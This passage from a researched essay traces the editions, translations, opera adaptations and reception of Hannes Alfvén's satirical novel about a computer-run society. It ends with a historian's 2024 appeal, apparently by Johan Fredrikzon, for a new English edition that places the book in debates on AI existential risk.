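In October 1973 the weekly newspaper *Die Zeit* ran a full-page article by Klaus Brunnstein, who had become a professor of applied computer science at Hamburg University that year. Its headline, "Mehr Demokratie durch Computer?" ("More democracy through computers?"), probably played on Chancellor Willy Brandt's 1969 promise to "dare more democracy".

According to Meyer-Spasche, Brunnstein began with Alfvén's story and then explained why the public needed to discuss what it wanted from computers. People could use computers only to streamline work and raise productivity, or they could make them the main tool of a society whose active members keep themselves informed.

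The second possibility is much more hopeful than anything in the book. In Alfvén's version of computer democracy, citizens soon leave the voting to their programs. Brunnstein seems to have used the story as a warning about what could happen if nobody discussed the matter in time.

Meyer-Spasche writes that the book "provoked" the article, which may overstate the book's influence. The German edition was already three years old, and Brunnstein was starting a job that would have required him to think about the uses of computers anyway. A funny story by a Nobel laureate was a good way to open a newspaper article on a dry subject. Brunnstein called for a public discussion, but Meyer-Spasche names no replies to him, so it is unclear whether his article started one.

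Meyer-Spasche credits Brunnstein with a successful later campaign, as a professor and as a politician in the liberal party FDP, for computer security and for privacy rules in German law. These rules included "informational self-determination", a person's right to decide what others may do with data about them. From 2002 to 2004 he was president of the International Federation for Information Processing. Meyer-Spasche does not claim that he owed any of this to Alfvén. The privacy work had little to do with the main danger in Alfvén's book, though a campaigner for computer security could have used the book's worldwide breakdown as an example.

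### Hungarian, and the languages with no record

The Hungarian translation is called *A nagy számítógép: tudományos fantasztikus regény* ("The great computer: a science fiction novel"). VIAF's *Alfvén, Hannes, 1908-1995*, a record that combines entries from many national libraries, lists it without a year, publisher or translator.

The source language is also unclear. *Nagy*, like *stora*, can mean either "big" or "great", so the adjective doesn't identify the source. The title, like Gollancz's *The Great Computer*, has no word for "tale", so the translator may have worked from the London edition, but a Hungarian publisher could just as easily have dropped the word independently. The subtitle calls the book science fiction, whereas the Bonniers cover called it "a vision". The national library in Budapest is the most likely place to find the missing details.

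The reference works may have missed other translations. Alfvén's record in VIAF lacks the German edition, perhaps because libraries filed it under Johannesson, who has separate headings. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists neither the German nor the Hungarian edition.

The VIAF record lists other books by Alfvén in Dutch, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Croatian, Russian, Armenian and Japanese, and in Danish or Norwegian, but not the novel in any of these languages. Its absence is most significant for Dutch, Spanish and Croatian, because publishers had published his popular books on atoms or antimatter in those languages and might well have considered the novel. It is less significant for Japanese, where the only title listed is a technical work on electricity in space.

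### The Swedish text after 1966

The Manifund appeal has the fullest list of later Swedish editions. The first was Bonniers' 1969 paperback, with art by Per Olof Ultvedt. In 1966 Ultvedt had worked with Niki de Saint Phalle and Jean Tinguely on *Hon* ("She"), a giant walk-in sculpture of a woman at Stockholm's Moderna Museet. Blomdahl then asked him to design the sets for the computer opera. Lundh's Triple Canopy essay mentions a few drawings, including a "computer cathedral" and a "computer service station".

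It is unclear whether Bonniers used any of the opera designs on the paperback. The appeal treats them as separate from the book's artwork, so they are probably different pictures. Still, the timing suggests a link between the paperback and the opera. Before Blomdahl's death ended the project, the Royal Opera had planned the premiere for the 1969–70 season, and Bonniers may have wanted a cheap edition ready for it.

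The appeal dates the next edition to 1987 and names the publisher as Pilgrim press. KTH's 2022 news article dates it to 1986 and adds that it carried Alfvén's own name. Both dates could be nearly right if the publisher printed 1986 in a book that reached the shops in early 1987.

Without a catalogue record, 1987 is the slightly better guess. The appeal's writer has studied the book since 2012 and names the publisher, while the KTH article gives no publisher and is unreliable on other details. But the article draws on Leif Handberg, who runs KTH's reactor hall and had come across Alfvén's afterword to a later edition. A copy of the book, or its entry in Libris, the Swedish libraries' joint catalogue, would settle the year.

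No other source confirms that Alfvén put his own name on this edition, but there is little reason to doubt it. Swedes had known for about twenty years that Johannesson was Alfvén. He was nearly eighty and had a Nobel Prize, so he had much less to lose from a novel than in 1966. According to the appeal, the book was reissued because people in the Nordic countries had begun to discuss AI again.

A third reissue, an illustrated edition from Nilleditions, followed in 2016 for the book's fiftieth anniversary. The appeal does not name the illustrator.

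### Alfvén's afterword

Only a second-hand account of the afterword is available. A reporter for the student magazine Osqledaren writes in a 2023 article on the KTH opera that Alfvén described in the "new edition" how his book was to have become an opera "already in 1968". The reporter does not identify the edition. The afterword most likely dates from the 1980s, since Alfvén died in 1995 and could not have written a new one for the 2016 edition. Nilleditions may have reprinted it, though, and the 1969 paperback remains a possibility.

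The year 1968 is probably inexact, since the Royal Opera had planned the premiere for later. Handberg also told Osqledaren that Blomdahl had started to write a libretto when he had his fatal heart attack, but according to Lundh's better-documented account, the Alfvéns wrote the draft libretto. Alfvén seems unlikely to have given away the credit, so the mistake more likely came from Handberg or the reporter than from the afterword.

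According to KTH's article, a friend brought Blomdahl the book in hospital, and Alfvén at first refused the opera because he found the book far too abstract. The article gives no source for these details, which may also come from the afterword. Neither article includes anything from the afterword about the pen name or the child's story.

The afterword's mention of the unfinished opera gave Handberg the idea for a new one, *The Tale of the Great Computing Machine*, by Carl and Åsa Unander-Scharin. It opened in KTH's underground reactor hall in December 2022. According to *The Tale*, an announcement on KTH's website, it will return there on 17 September 2027.

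### The proposal for a new English edition

KTH's article on the opera twice calls the book a cult classic in Silicon Valley, but gives no evidence. The Manifund appeal contradicts this, describing the book as largely forgotten outside Scandinavia. Its writer was a visiting scholar at Stanford, in Silicon Valley, in 2024.

The unsigned appeal is almost certainly by Johan Fredrikzon. It mentions a 2013 public radio podcast about the book and a doctoral dissertation on the digitalisation of Scandinavia. KTH's *Publications by Johan Fredrikzon* lists his 2013 item on the book beside another podcast, and includes a 2021 thesis on early digitalisation. Two historians at the same institute would be unlikely to match on all of this.

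Fredrikzon argues that the book belongs in the debate on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. His main point is that Alfvén's computers endanger people without being evil. People hand over one task after another because the machines are efficient and convenient, and they forget how to manage without them. Meanwhile, the connected systems become too complicated for anyone to oversee or repair. The danger is a breakdown in the running of society rather than a robot uprising. Fredrikzon knows of no earlier story in which superintelligence threatens humanity in this way.

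Fredrikzon also connects the book with the "intelligence explosion", an idea presented by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1962, in which a machine that is better than people at designing machines builds a still better one, and so on. He finds a slow, creeping version of this idea in the novel, which appeared almost fifty years before the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He is more careful about the idea that humans exist only to produce machines, and names Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) as a predecessor.

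The description of the slow handover is accurate, and it is the best reason to read the book now. Some other claims go too far. Fredrikzon writes of "extinction by obsolescence", but Alfvén's narrator does not expect people to die out. The disaster also happens before the computers can repair or copy themselves, so superintelligence has little to do with it.

E. M. Forster had told a similar story in "The Machine Stops" (1909), where people live inside a machine that provides everything, forget how to mend it and die when it fails. Fredrikzon does not mention Forster. Alfvén's more original addition was to continue the story after the collapse, with the survivors deciding that it was safest to trust the machines even more.

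The appeal also argues that a short, funny novel can reach people who would never open a policy paper. Fredrikzon offered to write an introduction and suggested basing the design on the 1966 Swedish and 1968 American editions, perhaps with some of Ultvedt's art. He expected the publisher to spend $30,000 to $40,000 and put his own costs at $20,000. That included $10,000 for managing the project, $5,000 for promotion, and $5,000 for a new translation in case he wanted one and the publisher did not. He had not yet established who held the rights to the text or to Walford's translation.

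A note dated 7 November, evidently in 2024, adds that Stanford University Press had expressed interest and that only the funding was missing. The rights were unsettled, so money was probably not the only obstacle. No new English edition seems to have appeared by December 2026. Neither the appeal nor KTH's announcement of the 2027 performances mentions one, although the announcement recommends the story as being as relevant as ever.
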